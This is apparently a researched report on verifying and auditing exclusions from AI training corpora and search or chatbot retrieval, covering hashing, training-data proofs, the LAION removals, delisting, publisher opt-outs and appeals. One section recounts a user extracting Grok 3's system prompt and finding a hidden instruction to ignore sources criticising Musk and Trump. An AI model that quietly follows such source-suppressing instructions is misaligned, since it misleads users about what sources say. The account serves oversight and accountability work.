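Each document in the corpus is cut into consecutive pieces of 50 characters. A search checks every run of 50 characters in the teacher's page against these pieces. A page of 2,000 characters has 1,951 such runs, so about two would match by accident if the page were absent. If the page is in the corpus, about 39 matches will appear at intervals of exactly 50 characters. The chance of even one accidental pair at that spacing is about 0.2%, so the full pattern is strong evidence that the page is in the corpus.

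Short passages are less reliable to check because a passage needs at least 99 characters to be sure of containing one whole piece. *Model See, Model Do?* (2026) had this problem when it used a Data Portrait of a code corpus to look for short bugs and their fixes. Padding a snippet with the code around it meant that a match could come entirely from the padding.

A Bloom filter never misses a piece of text that was added to it, so if a long passage gives no matches, the developer didn't add that passage. The passage may still be in the training data, because a developer who wanted to hide a newspaper's articles could build the filter from a corpus without them. An inspector therefore has to rebuild the filter from the committed corpus and check that the two files match. This would be practical, since building the filter for the Pile took 12 hours on one 40-core machine.

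Developers could publish a second portrait, of the removed set, so that authors could find out whether a filter had removed their pages. This would be safe for most quality filters but a bad idea for a privacy filter, because the portrait's Bloom filter would hide only text that people can't guess. Someone who knew most of a sentence about a person could try every possible phone number in it until one matched.

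### Tying the corpus to the model

A developer could commit to a clean corpus and then train on a different one. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, set out to detect this. In their scheme, the developer gives a trusted verifier the data, the code and copies of the model saved during training. The starting weights and the order of the documents both come from a random seed,

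s = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, r),

where H is a hash function, d₁, d₂ and so on are the documents, and r is a random number that the developer picks. Changing one document changes the seed and so reshuffles everything, which stops the developer from working backward to a false dataset that fits the finished model.

A model predicts a document unusually well just after training on it, so the verifier then checks for this effect. If the developer claims to have trained on certain documents between two saved copies of the model, the later copy should show it. Running the new tests on 1% of the data takes about 1.3% of the original training computation. If part of the training looks suspicious, the verifier repeats that part and compares the results.

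The researchers tested the scheme mainly on a 124-million-parameter model, with 18 segments between saved copies. The scheme could detect that a developer had secretly skipped as little as 5% of a segment's documents. Secret additions are harder to detect, because the verifier doesn't know what to look for. Repeating a segment revealed that the developer had added 5% of data from a different source, but the verifier has to pick the right segment. Repeating three random segments takes about a sixth of the compute of the original run, and finds a change confined to one segment only one time in six. An unusually large jump in the weights may also reveal such a change.

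Publishers mostly worry about secret additions, but their articles would be a much smaller share of the data. A thousand articles of 1,000 tokens each would make up 0.2% of one segment in this experiment. Choi and colleagues say the method can't yet detect copyright violations. The method is better suited to catching a developer who hid a large dataset than one who kept a newspaper's back catalogue after promising to delete it.

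Zero-knowledge proofs could give a firmer guarantee, because they let a developer prove that it carried out a computation correctly without revealing the private data involved. But the proofs are slow to produce. The review *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, November 2026) reports that proving one step of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) takes two to four minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a system that ties fine-tuning to approved data and takes 17 to 31 seconds per step. At that rate, ten thousand steps would take two to four days, which a company might accept for an important model. A laptop can check the combined proof in about 0.13 seconds.

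Both figures are for methods that update only a small set of added parameters. Proving that a large model was trained from scratch as recorded would be far harder. If the proof also took 1,000 times as long as the training, Reflection AI's pretraining run of nearly four weeks would take about 75 years to prove on the same chips.

Newer systems reduce the computation needed by proving less. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the developer commits to a model before an auditor chooses test text, then proves how well the model predicts that text. Proving the main operations takes about two minutes for a 13-billion-parameter model, however long the training lasted. This could support the impact figures in an exclusion record, since the developer couldn't switch to a better model for the test, but it doesn't show which data the developer trained on.

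Similar proofs exist for deleting data from an already trained model. In *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (2022), Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues have the company prove that it ran the deletion procedure and that the deleted item isn't in the new training set. They tested this on simple statistical models and neural networks. *zkUnlearner* (2025) adds protection against the forged batches that Thudi and colleagues described. For large models, an option that needs less computation is to train on chips that record and sign what they run, but then everyone has to trust the chip's maker.

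A developer could now adopt the parts that need few resources by publishing a root before training, deriving the random seed from the data, and keeping the saved copies of the model for an inspector. These steps wouldn't prove that every page was handled as claimed, but to carry out a large deception undetected, the developer would have to pass several checks it couldn't fully predict.

### What a matching hash misses

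All these methods identify particular strings of text. If another site copies the algebra page and corrects one comma, the copy has a completely different hash. The developer could then prove that the teacher's version is absent while training on the copy.

Data Portraits catch some of these near-copies, because changing one word spoils only one or two of the page's 40 pieces. Another option is to compare the sets of short word sequences in two documents, A and B, by their Jaccard similarity,

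J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

the number of sequences they share divided by the number that appear in either. Many developers already estimate this number when they remove duplicates, so they could use it to answer removal requests as well.

Neither method finds a paraphrase or a Spanish translation. Software that compares meaning can find both, but it makes more mistakes, as Xin's tests on mathematics problems showed. A newspaper that asked to exclude everything close in meaning to its articles could easily remove its competitors' reports of the same events.

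Developers should therefore say exactly what they checked, for example "We found no exact copy of these 4,000 articles, and no document with a Jaccard similarity above 0.8", so that an inspector can test the claim. An inspector can't test "The model contains none of your work", because a summary of an article, or an AI-written answer based on it, may have entered the corpus from somewhere else.

### Removals that nobody can publish

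Some removed material is illegal to possess, and some is dangerous to share. The best-known case involves LAION-5B, a list of 5.85 billion links to images with captions. The German nonprofit LAION released it in 2022, and developers trained versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion on parts of it.

In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported 3,226 suspected links to child sexual abuse images in the LAION-5B dataset. Outside organisations, including the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, confirmed 1,008 of them. Researchers generally can't lawfully view such images, so Thiel shortlisted links using scores from LAION's own safety classifier. PhotoDNA, a Microsoft tool, then compared the images with a database of known abuse material. Its hashes describe how an image looks, so they still match after someone resizes or slightly alters it.

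LAION withdrew the dataset that month. In August 2024 it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, with about 5.5 billion links. It had removed 2,236 links by matching the dataset against lists from child protection organisations, including the Canadian centre and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation. That total includes the 1,008 confirmed links. Many of the other links had probably stopped working by then, so fewer abuse images were likely still online.

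The 2,236 links made up about one in every 2.6 million, so an ordinary audit of 1,070 random links would almost certainly have found none of them. Finding them took lists of known images and a classifier that narrowed the search.

LAION also had to tell people with old copies what to delete without giving them a directory of abuse images. It suggested comparing the two versions and deleting every link missing from the new one. Most of the missing links are harmless, so the comparison doesn't reveal which ones led to abuse images. But someone whose harmless picture disappeared can't tell why. LAION could safely have published the number of links removed for each reason.

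Outsiders can check secret removals in three main ways, which suit different material.

| Method | Best suited to | Who sees the material | What everyone else takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash matching by a trusted body | Known child abuse images | Only the body that keeps the list | That the list is accurate, and that the developer ran every item against it |
| Inspectors with security clearance | Weapons-related biology and chemistry | A few approved specialists | The inspectors' judgment and independence |
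| Secure data room | Copyrighted text, trade secrets, spam rules | Opposing experts, on the company's machines | That the room holds all the data, and that the search tools work |

Hash matching exposes the fewest people to the material, but it finds only images that someone has already reported, so it can't show whether a classifier that looks for new images has removed some by mistake. To check for those mistakes, a child protection organisation would have to review a sample of the removed images that aren't on any list, under its own legal authority.

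Inspectors can judge new material and count mistakes. They would be especially useful for a filter like O'Brien and colleagues' biology word list, which flags many harmless web pages. Cleared specialists could go through a sample, set aside the dangerous pages and let ordinary reviewers see the rest. The specialists might share the developer's view that removing too much does no harm, so some of them should come from fields whose material the filter removes, such as vaccine research.

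The copyright case against OpenAI shows what can go wrong in a data room. Lawyers for the New York Times and other publishers searched training data on machines that OpenAI controlled. In November 2024 they told the court that OpenAI's engineers had erased programs and search results from one of the machines, after the publishers' side had spent more than 150 hours searching. They said they had no reason to think it was deliberate. The publishers have since asked the judge to sanction OpenAI. According to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*, they accuse it of concealing for two years that it had tools to search the training data for their content. Whether or not the accusation is true, visitors to a data room depend on the host for search tools and complete data. A root published before training would let them confirm that the files in the room were the ones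 the developer had committed to, and an agreed list of search tools would partly address their reliance on the host for tools.

Rules that spammers could exploit need to stay secret only while they are in use. A developer can combine the exact rule with a long random number and publish a hash of the two. The random number stops anyone from working out the rule's threshold by trying every possible value. When the developer retires the rule, it publishes the rule and the number, so anyone can check that it didn't rewrite the rule after receiving complaints.

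Whichever method applies, the developer shouldn't choose the sample that inspectors read. It should first publish the root of its log of removed items. Someone else then draws a public random number that determines which entries the inspectors see. If the developer can't produce a sampled item and had no legal duty to delete it, the inspectors should count it as a false removal. Otherwise, a developer could lower its measured error rate by discarding items it had wrongly removed.

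## Exclusions from search indexes and other retrieval systems

A model's training corpus stays fixed after training, so an inspector can check it months later, but a search index can change between two queries on the same afternoon. If nobody saved the earlier version of the index, the owner of a missing page may have only a screenshot to prove that it was missing.

Companies can also usually reverse a retrieval exclusion, which they mostly can't do with a trained model. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) reports in *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) that Google said it could stop adding a publisher's pages to certain models but could not feasibly remove pages it had already added. Google can hide the same pages from its AI search answers within days and restore them later.

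Retrieval exclusions can also depend on who is searching. The operator of a search system can hide a page from people in France but show it to people in Canada, or hide a file from residents but show it to council staff. Two people may therefore disagree about whether a page is missing even though each is accurately reporting their own results.

### Where a page can drop out

| Mechanism | How soon it works | What an outsider may notice |
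|---|---|---|
| Crawler block | About a day for OpenAI's search | The site's robots.txt file, which is public |
| Index rule | Minutes for a blocklist; up to months for a tag on the page | The page is missing even when someone searches for an exact sentence from it |
| Ranking penalty | When the operator next ranks pages | An exact sentence finds the page, but ordinary questions don't |
| Opt-out from AI answers | A few days | The page appears in ordinary results but not in AI answers |
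| System prompt | The next conversation | Plain search finds the page, but the chatbot ignores it |
| Output block | The next answer | An error message, or an answer that breaks off |

A tag on the page takes effect only after the crawler returns and reads it, which can take from several days to several months, according to Google's *AI features and your website*. A system prompt, the set of instructions that a company puts in front of every conversation, needs no new crawl. A system prompt or an output block hides the page from the reader but leaves it in the index.

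A ranking penalty matters more in an AI answer than in a list of links. Suppose a page scores 0.90 for a question and the tenth-best of the other pages scores 0.62. A penalty that multiplies the page's score by 0.6 lowers it to 0.54, which puts it outside the top ten. Someone reading a list of links could still scroll down to the page, but a chatbot that receives only the top ten would not receive it.

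A search engine's penalties can differ by region, so the same article could rank differently in Paris and London. Google's policy on "site reputation abuse" demotes sites that host other people's low-quality pages, such as a medical site with a page promoting casinos. In November 2025 the European Commission began investigating whether the policy treated news publishers unfairly. Google changed the policy in August 2026 for users in the European Economic Area only, according to ITIF's *Google’s Spam Policy Change Shows the Costs of DMA Compliance* (2026). ITIF is a think tank critical of the EU rules behind the investigation.

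### Grok's instruction to ignore critics

In February 2025, shortly after xAI, which Elon Musk owns, released its Grok 3 chatbot, a user asked the chatbot who spread the most disinformation on X and told it to print all the instructions it was following. According to eWeek, the list included "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". VentureBeat found the same line in screenshots from a user known as Wyatt Walls.

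Chatbots sometimes invent instructions, so the screenshots were fairly weak evidence until Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, confirmed the change. According to Fortune (2025), he said that an employee had edited the prompt without asking for confirmation, that xAI reversed the edit once users pointed it out, and that Musk was not involved. He added that the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". When Futurism asked a similar question after the reversal, Grok answered that people frequently identify Musk as a major spreader of disinformation, and the instructions it printed no longer mentioned ignoring sources.

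The edit removed nothing from any index, so Grok's search could still fetch a newspaper's article about Musk, but the prompt now instructed the model to disregard it. The instruction didn't always work: Walls got Grok to criticise both men while it was in force. The newspaper would have seen nothing unusual in its crawler records or search rankings. Users found the instruction because Grok would print its prompt, and a company that trained its model to keep the prompt secret might have kept such an instruction in place for months.

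A log would have shown when the line was added, which user account added it, that nobody approved it, and how many answers Grok gave before xAI removed it. It could also have been used to check Babuschkin's explanation, which otherwise rests on his word. Requiring a second person to approve any change to the live prompt would probably have prevented the episode.

### The names that stopped ChatGPT

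In late November 2024, Reddit users noticed that ChatGPT could not print the name David Mayer. When people asked who he was, an error message replaced the answer partway through, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. Typing the name anywhere in a prompt also ended the chat. In 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'*, a reporter got the same result with Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley, two American law professors.

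Outsiders tried to work out why ChatGPT would not print certain names. Some Reddit users suspected a connection with David Mayer de Rothschild, but nobody found any evidence for one. The New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI cites work by both professors, so another reporter tried other authors cited there, and ChatGPT printed their names. It also printed the name of Mark Walters, who had sued OpenAI for defamation. These tests showed that ChatGPT was not blocking everyone cited in the lawsuit or everyone who had sued OpenAI for defamation, but they did not reveal the actual rule.

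OpenAI first said ChatGPT may withhold information about people to protect their privacy. It later said one of its tools had "mistakenly flagged this name", and fixed the error. Other names stayed blocked, including those of both professors, according to The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things*. OpenAI did not explain why.

A log of blocked names would have shown whether a person or a program added each name, whether someone had requested the block, and what text triggered it. The trigger matters because many people are called David Mayer. If one of them had asked for privacy, blocking the name would also have stopped ChatGPT from answering questions about the others. A daily count of interrupted chats could have exposed the mistake before Reddit users did. For the names that stayed blocked, OpenAI could have published the type of reason, such as a privacy request or a legal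 threat, without giving details.

### Delisting and removal requests

Since a 2014 ruling by the EU's highest court, European law has given people the right to ask a search engine to delist results that appear when someone searches for their name. The search engine must comply if the information is inadequate, irrelevant, no longer relevant or excessive, unless the public interest in keeping the results outweighs the request. Google's *Requests to delist content under European privacy law* gives running totals of requests and delisted web addresses.

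Google received nearly 24,200 requests from Poland to remove search results in 2025, up about 75% from roughly 13,800 in 2024, according to Polskie Radio's *Surge in Polish requests to remove search results* (2026). Google also studied the first 2.4 million right to be forgotten requests and found that private individuals accounted for 85% of the web addresses, while politicians and officials asked it to delist 33,937, according to ITPro's *Google receives 2.4 million right to be forgotten requests*. Many requests concerned social media and directory pages, or news and government pages about people's legal history.

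These figures show how often people ask Google to exclude pages and how often it agrees, but not how often it decides wrongly. Google also publishes some anonymised examples, which it chooses itself. An outside reviewer would need a random sample of decisions, including refusals, and the pages they concern to estimate how often Google errs.

A delisted page remains in the index, and people can still find it with search terms other than the person's name. This is a problem for chatbots, which often rewrite a question before searching. A user might ask about a named dentist's old conviction, and the chatbot might search for the town, year and offence without the name. The delisting would then fail even though no one had broken the rule on name searches.

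Copyright requests leave a better public record. Google says its teams check each notice and delist the address if the notice is complete and they find no other problem. Google and some other companies also send copies of many removal requests to Lumen, a public archive that began as a project at Harvard. A publisher whose page has disappeared from search results can search Lumen for a notice that lists it, which would be strong evidence of the cause. The absence of a notice proves little, because companies contribute voluntarily and the archive can't sensibly publish a privacy request that repeats the information someone wants hidden.

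### Sanctioned media and source ratings

The EU banned the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik shortly after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and has since sanctioned others. It is less clear how far the ban applies to a chatbot's summary of one of their articles.

In 2025 the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group, asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek 300 questions about the war in Ukraine in five languages. About 18% of the answers cited sources linked to the Russian state, according to Odessa Journal's *AI is advancing Russian propaganda narratives in Europe*. The rate was just over 10% for neutral questions and 25% for manipulative ones, so an auditor's choice of questions can more than double the rate. The 18% also includes answers citing sources that aren't sanctioned, so it can't show how often a blocklist of sanctioned domains would have changed an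 answer.

In June and August 2026, Reporters Without Borders tested whether chatbots block material from banned outlets at all by asking for it directly. The Insider reports that ChatGPT, Claude and Grok supplied it. The ISD test measures what chatbots offer unprompted, so a company could do well on it and still fail this one.

Chatbot links also led to at least 300,000 visits to eight Kremlin-linked sites in the last quarter of 2025, according to Espreso's *AI chatbots quietly driving hundreds of thousands of users to Kremlin propaganda* (2026). Some of those visitors may have been outside the EU, where the ban doesn't apply.

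Even a company that blocks every sanctioned domain will miss copies. The German Marshall Fund's *Catch Me If EU Can* describes mirror sites, which are identical copies of banned sites at unblocked addresses. ISD found that Grok often linked to X posts by RT journalists, as Euronews (2025) reports. Blocking those accounts would be a decision about individual people and need a separate ground. An audit should therefore sort citations into banned domains, mirrors, reposts and articles by other outlets that quote the banned ones. The last group is often journalism debunking propaganda, which a crude filter would also remove.

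Apart from sanctions, companies can use reliability ratings to exclude sites. Firms such as NewsGuard score news sites, and a chatbot's owner can drop those below a chosen score. This works like a quality classifier's threshold, except that it applies to a whole publisher. A cutoff of 60 out of 100 excludes everything from a site that scores 59, including its accurate court reports, although the publisher at least has a score to dispute. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that xAI told Grok in July 2025 to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased. That amounts to a low rating for thousands of outlets at once, with no list or score that any one newspaper could correct.

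### Publishers' controls over AI answers

Many publishers want to keep their content out of Google's AI answers but stay in its search results. Google began testing a setting for this in June 2026 and was rolling it out worldwide by early September. Google's *Search generative AI control* explains that content from an excluded site can't appear in AI answers or be used to generate them. Sites are included by default. The setting doesn't affect training, which site owners have to opt out of through a separate control called Google-Extended, or ordinary search results, which they can opt out of with a "noindex" tag.

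A section of a site inherits the parent site's setting unless the owner changes it for that section. If the schoolteacher's algebra pages are part of the school's website, they are removed too when the school opts out. Outsiders can read a robots.txt file, but they can't see this setting, which is in the owner's Google account. Someone who finds the algebra pages missing from AI answers can't tell whether Google or the school excluded them.

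Site owners have one new way to detect a possible exclusion. Google's *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console* (2026) announced a report on how often a site appears in AI features. A drop to zero in a single day suggests an exclusion, while a slow decline looks more like weaker ranking.

Google announced the setting on the day the CMA ordered it to offer one. The CMA set the order to take effect six months later, on December 3, 2026, and gave Google until March 2027 to add controls for individual pages. Google had objected that page-level controls would require constant recrawling, but the CMA saw no evidence of that. The order covers answers shown to users in the UK, wherever the publisher is. Under the order, Google may still take opted-out content from open datasets that someone else collected.

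The CMA's *Notice under Section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*, a second order, bears more directly on exclusion. From December 17, it bars Google from ranking a publisher lower for opting out of AI answers, declining to advertise or exercising its legal rights against Google. Google must give 30 business days' notice of ranking changes that publishers could act on, and 15 for other significant changes that it can explain. It must also answer challenges to penalties that its staff impose by hand, but the order creates no right to an individual answer about automated penalties.

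The EU has not yet decided whether the opt-out gives publishers a real choice. In December 2025, the European Commission opened an antitrust case on Google's use of publishers' content for AI. In July 2026, it asked publishers whether they planned to use the new setting and what would persuade them to (Stanciuc, 2026, *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google’s AI opt-out is any use*). Publishers that stay in may lose readers who are satisfied with the summary, while those that opt out disappear from a part of the page that users increasingly see first. According to Search Engine Journal, a site that opts out could also lose its place in Top Stories. Low take-up would therefore be weak evidence that publishers are happy with AI answers.

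### How to audit by query

None of these measures lets an outsider see the index, and the EU's public summary of training data leaves retrieved material out. Outsiders have to ask questions and study the answers:

1. Write the queries before seeing any results. Include ordinary questions that the page answers, and an exact sentence that appears nowhere else.
2. Ask each one several times in new sessions, on different days and from each country that matters. Save the answers, sources and times.
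3. Run the same queries on an independent index. Many small search engines license their results from a larger one, so check that the two are really separate.
4. Track some comparison pages, including pages that rank near the missing one in the independent index and pages that rank far below it.
5. Publish a test page with a made-up word on a site that the crawler already visits. Confirm in the server's records that the crawler has fetched it, then search for the word.
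6. Ask the owner of the missing page about robots.txt, "noindex" tags and opt-outs.

The test page shows whether the method works. If the system can't find the test page a week after its crawler fetched it, failing to find another page is only weak evidence that the other page was excluded.

### Exclusion, low ranking or chance

Suppose a small newspaper, the Harbour Gazette, investigates a chatbot company's data centre, and the company's chatbot never cites the story. An auditor writes 12 ordinary questions about the data centre and asks each one five times. They also run 20 searches for exact sentences from each page. The names and numbers are invented.

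| Page | Rank in independent index | Questions with at least one citation | Exact-sentence searches that found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gazette investigation | 3 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 20 |
| Rival newspaper's report | 4 | 6 of 12 | 20 of 20 |
| Obscure blog post | 46 | 0 of 12 | 19 of 20 |
| Auditor's test page | 1, for its made-up word | Not tested | 20 of 20 |

The Gazette does no better than the blog on ordinary questions, but searching for exact sentences from each shows a difference. The blog post turns up, so it is in the index and only ranks low, while the Gazette's article doesn't turn up even when no other page could match.

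Chance is also an unlikely explanation. If q is the probability that a question produces a citation, then the probability of none in n questions is

(1 − q)ⁿ.

If the Gazette's article had the same 50% chance as its rival's of appearing in the results for each question, the chance of it missing all 12 would be 0.5¹², or one in 4,096. The auditor should count the 12 questions, not the 60 runs, because repeating a question tends to return the same sources. The result also depends on the rival being a fair comparison. If the Gazette's real chance were only 10%, its article would miss all 12 questions about 28% of the time, and the auditor would need 29 questions to bring that below 5%.

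The Gazette then checks its server records and finds that the crawler fetched the article on Monday. The Gazette hasn't opted out of anything, so the remaining explanations are a technical fault or an exclusion by the company. If the company also offers search without a chatbot and the article appears there, the likely cause is the system prompt or another rule in the chatbot. If the chatbot's answers include a rewritten version of the story from another website, the rule probably targets the Gazette's domain and not the subject.

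This evidence justifies reviewing the exclusion but not overturning it, because the company might be obeying a court order it can't discuss.

An auditor who screens many publishers needs to retest the flagged ones with new questions. With a 5% false-alarm rate, a check of 200 newspapers would wrongly flag about ten as excluded, and the retest would clear most of them.

### Running an index of your own

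A council whose assistant answers from the council's own records can audit exclusions far more easily, because it can compare the documents it holds with those in the index. Suppose it holds 40,000 documents and the index contains 31,000. Of the 9,000 missing, 6,200 are more than ten years old, 1,900 carry a "sensitive" label, 500 are duplicates and 400 have no recorded reason. Those 400 deserve attention first, because they may well be scanned letters that the software couldn't read and nobody decided to exclude.

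The council needs to sample the old documents to estimate how many are still in force. If staff read 100 and find that 18 are, such as leases and planning conditions, then the age rule hides roughly 1,100 of these documents, and probably between 650 and 1,600. The index may also still hold a 2023 policy that the council replaced last year. A rule that removes replaced documents would do what the age rule was meant to do.

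Staff should test access to sensitive documents by running the same queries from a resident's account, a caseworker's and a manager's, to check that each finds the files it should and no others. After every removal, they should also search for an exact sentence from the deleted document. Retrieval systems usually split a document into passages and store each one separately, so deleting the original can leave passages that the assistant still quotes.

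When a search finds nothing, the assistant should state what its index leaves out. Replying "No such lease exists" would be false if the lease is just too old to be in the index. Officials answering a formal request for information should search the full records.

The council's change log should have an entry for every change to an index rule, ranking setting, system prompt or output block:

| Field | Example |
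|---|---|
| Start and end | On: November 3, 2026, 09:14. Off: still in force |
| Where it acts | Index rule |
| Exact change | Before: no age limit. After: drop documents dated before November 3, 2016 |
| Reason | Residents were getting outdated guidance |
| People | Written by a search engineer; approved by the head of records |
| Who it affects | Residents and staff |
| Documents removed | 6,200, with a saved list |
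| Test queries | 40 fixed questions, asked before and after; three answers lost their main source |
| Expiry | Lapses on May 3, 2027, unless someone renews it |

The system should automatically record the time, the account and the exact change, because a person in a hurry will forget to record them. Urgent removals can't always wait for approval. If someone uploads a child's medical file by mistake, an engineer should block it at once and a second person should review the block within a day.

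The council also needs a short record of each answer, listing the documents the search found, any that a rule dropped, and the version of the settings in force. At 10,000 questions a day, with 50 documents per question and 20 bytes per document, these records take up 10 megabytes a day, or less than 4 gigabytes a year. They can leave out the text of the questions, which may be private. If a tenant complains that last Tuesday's answer ignored a lease, staff can look up which rule dropped the lease.

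## Handling challenges to an exclusion

The council's staff can find out in minutes which rule excluded the tenant's lease, but someone then has to decide whether to restore it and whether the rule is at fault. A company that trains a model on billions of web pages faces the same decisions, but most authors don't know that their pages were excluded, and training may have finished before anyone complains.

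A full appeal procedure covers notice, standing (who may complain), grounds, a first review, an independent review, a remedy and publication of the results. No AI developer seems to run one for pages that its filters removed, though a few accept requests to remove material. The Apertus project gives email addresses for requests to remove personal data or copyrighted text, and says it will reflect deletion requests in an output filter that users can install on top of the model. BigCode, the project behind StarCoder, built a tool called "Am I in The Stack?" that lets programmers check whether its dataset contains their code and ask to have it left out of later versions. Neither project advertises a way to request that a filtered page be restored, so the best examples of appeal procedures come from social media, search engines, libraries and Wikipedia.

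### Notice

Social media companies can notify people because every post comes from an account. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform that restricts a post must send its author a statement of reasons giving the facts, the rule behind the decision and the ways to appeal.

A training pipeline has no user accounts through which to notify people that their pages were excluded. If a filter removes 8% of ten billion pages, sending a notice for each one would take 800 million messages, many of them to spammers or to sites with no working address. If one recipient in a thousand objected, the company would receive 800,000 complaints. Reviewing them at ten minutes each would take about 133,000 hours, or a year's work for about 75 people.

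| Method | Who finds out | In its favour | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look-up tool | Anyone who thinks to check | Costs little, and can name the rule that removed a page | Most authors will never check |
| Notice to domains | Site owners | Reaches people who weren't looking | Misses authors on shared platforms |
| Public comment on a rule | Anyone interested, before training starts | Can prevent the mistake | Organised groups reply more than the people affected |

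The look-up tool should come first, since a developer that keeps a log of verdicts already has the data the tool needs. Notice to domains works better if owners sign up for it than if the developer notifies only the sites that lost the most pages, because those will mostly be spam sites. An owner could prove control of a domain by posting a code on it, as Google's webmaster tools already require, and then receive a summary after each filtering run. Public comment takes the most effort, so a developer might reserve it for its largest and most disputed rules and publish each draft exclusion record a month before the full run.

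Some exclusions start with a third party's complaint, such as a rival's allegation of copying, and an author can't answer the complaint without reading it. If a search engine delists a website or changes its ranking after a third party's notice, Article 5(4) of the EU's 2019 Platform-to-Business Regulation entitles the site's owner to inspect the notice. Article 5(6) lets the search engine's operator withhold its algorithms and any information that would enable people to harm consumers by manipulating search results. An AI developer could adopt both rules almost word for word.

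EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, still listed the regulation as in force on September 1, 2026, but the European Commission has proposed repealing it through a bill called the Digital Omnibus. Austria, Belgium, Italy and the Netherlands oppose a full repeal. Their *Non-paper on the repeal of the P2B Regulation in the Digital omnibus* says the proposal would keep only the articles on restrictions, complaints and enforcement, plus a few definitions, until the end of 2032. The repeal would therefore end the right to inspect a notice.

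The repeal of the P2B Regulation is not law yet. On October 21, the Council of the EU announced the member states' negotiating position (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). Svenskt Näringsliv, a Swedish business federation, reported on December 7 that disagreements within the European Parliament's largest group had paused its talks (*Digital Omnibus*). Göhsl (2026) argues in *The EU May Repeal P2B Regulation as Part of Its Digital Omnibus* that lawmakers would first have to renegotiate the Digital Markets Act, which borrows definitions from the regulation.

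### Standing and grounds

If only site owners can complain, the company can easily verify complainants' identities, and the caseload stays small. But this leaves out other people affected by an exclusion. For example, a speaker of African American Language may notice that a model handles it badly, yet have written none of the removed pages. Owners could therefore have the right to challenge the removal of their pages, while anyone affected by a gap in the data, or a group that represents them, could challenge an exclusion rule.

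Article 14 of the Platform-to-Business Regulation lets nonprofits sue on behalf of businesses if they represent those businesses on a sustained basis, disclose their members and funding, and keep funders from unduly influencing their decisions. Similar conditions for groups that challenge exclusions would make it harder for a spam network to set up a front group. Uptake of the Article 14 right has been slow, though. Bundesnetzagentur's *Platform-to-business Regulation* reports that the German regulator designated the country's first such association, for online retailers, in March 2026.

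A complaint could make any of four claims:

1. The page does not meet the stated ground.
2. The pipeline misapplied its own rule, for example because it garbled the text.
3. The rule makes too many mistakes, either overall or for one group.
4. The ground itself is unacceptable.

The burden of proof should depend on the claim. In Huang and Grote's account, a person who contests a single decision has to find the error, while developers and the organisations that use a model have to show that it is reliable overall. A schoolteacher who contests the exclusion of a page of algebra can reasonably be asked to explain why it isn't gibberish. Only the developer has all the removed data, so the developer should have to defend the exclusion rule's error rate.

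Huang and Grote also suggest letting people test a limited number of changes to see whether a decision changes. An author could submit a page with one sentence rewritten to learn whether that sentence caused the removal. Ten tries would probably be enough for an honest author and too few for a spammer to work out how the classifier behaves, although a spammer with a thousand domains would get ten thousand tries. Huang and Grote warn that these tests are poor at revealing errors in the data. If the extraction software lost half the page, rewriting a sentence won't show it, so the look-up tool should also display the text that the filter scored.

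### The first review

The DSA requires platforms to review complaints promptly and bars them from deciding complaints by automated means alone. The European Parliament's written question *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* (2026) asks the Commission how it enforces this ban. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally. An independent analysis, *DSA appeals do they work*, found a reversal rate of 39.1% among the 45.3 million complaints with a known outcome in the second half of 2025. That rate excludes 17.8 million complaints that Google Search reported without a breakdown of outcomes.

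These figures show that platforms find millions of their own mistakes when people appeal. The 30% and 39% figures aren't error rates for all decisions, because people mostly appeal when they think they have a case.

American libraries have handled complaints about books for decades through a process called reconsideration. Typically, the person complaining fills in a form that asks whether they have read the whole book. A committee then reads the book, compares it with the library's written selection policy and replies in writing, and the complainant can appeal to the library's board. Reading the whole work is a good rule for AI data too, since C4's word list removed long pages for containing a single listed word.

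When someone challenges a library book, it normally stays on the shelf during the review. This protects readers because most complainants want a book removed. But a teacher who challenges the exclusion of an algebra page wants it restored, so leaving things as they are would keep the page out. A developer could instead restore harmless pages to a search index during the review, since it can easily remove them again. Pages that a safety filter removed should stay out until the review ends.

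Someone who didn't write the exclusion rule should review the challenge. They need the page, the extracted text and the result of every rule, since more than one rule may have excluded the page.

### Independent review

A panel inside the company can work quickly and see confidential information, but complainants may not trust it. Few people will sue over a web page, even though a court can issue binding orders. The DSA provides for an option between the two, private dispute bodies that national regulators certify. Hughes (2026), in *The DSA’s Sleeping Giant is Waking Up*, notes that the law requires these bodies to be impartial and to charge users little or nothing. Platforms must pay for the process and engage in good faith, but the decisions don't bind them.

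Hughes runs one of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe. The Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers the year to March 2026.

| Outcome | Decisions |
|---|---|
| Overturned after reviewing the content | 1,714 |
| Upheld after reviewing the content | 1,193 |
| Decided for the user because the platform sent no content | 7,378 |

The centre overturned 59% of the decisions it could properly review. Including default decisions would raise this to 88%, but they are not evidence of whether a post broke the rules. For removed posts involving nudity or sexual activity, the centre overturned 111 of 229 decisions (48%). One case concerned a Czech photographer's artistic nude, which was blurred as Meta's rules require. The photographer complained in December 2025, and Meta restored the picture in March 2026.

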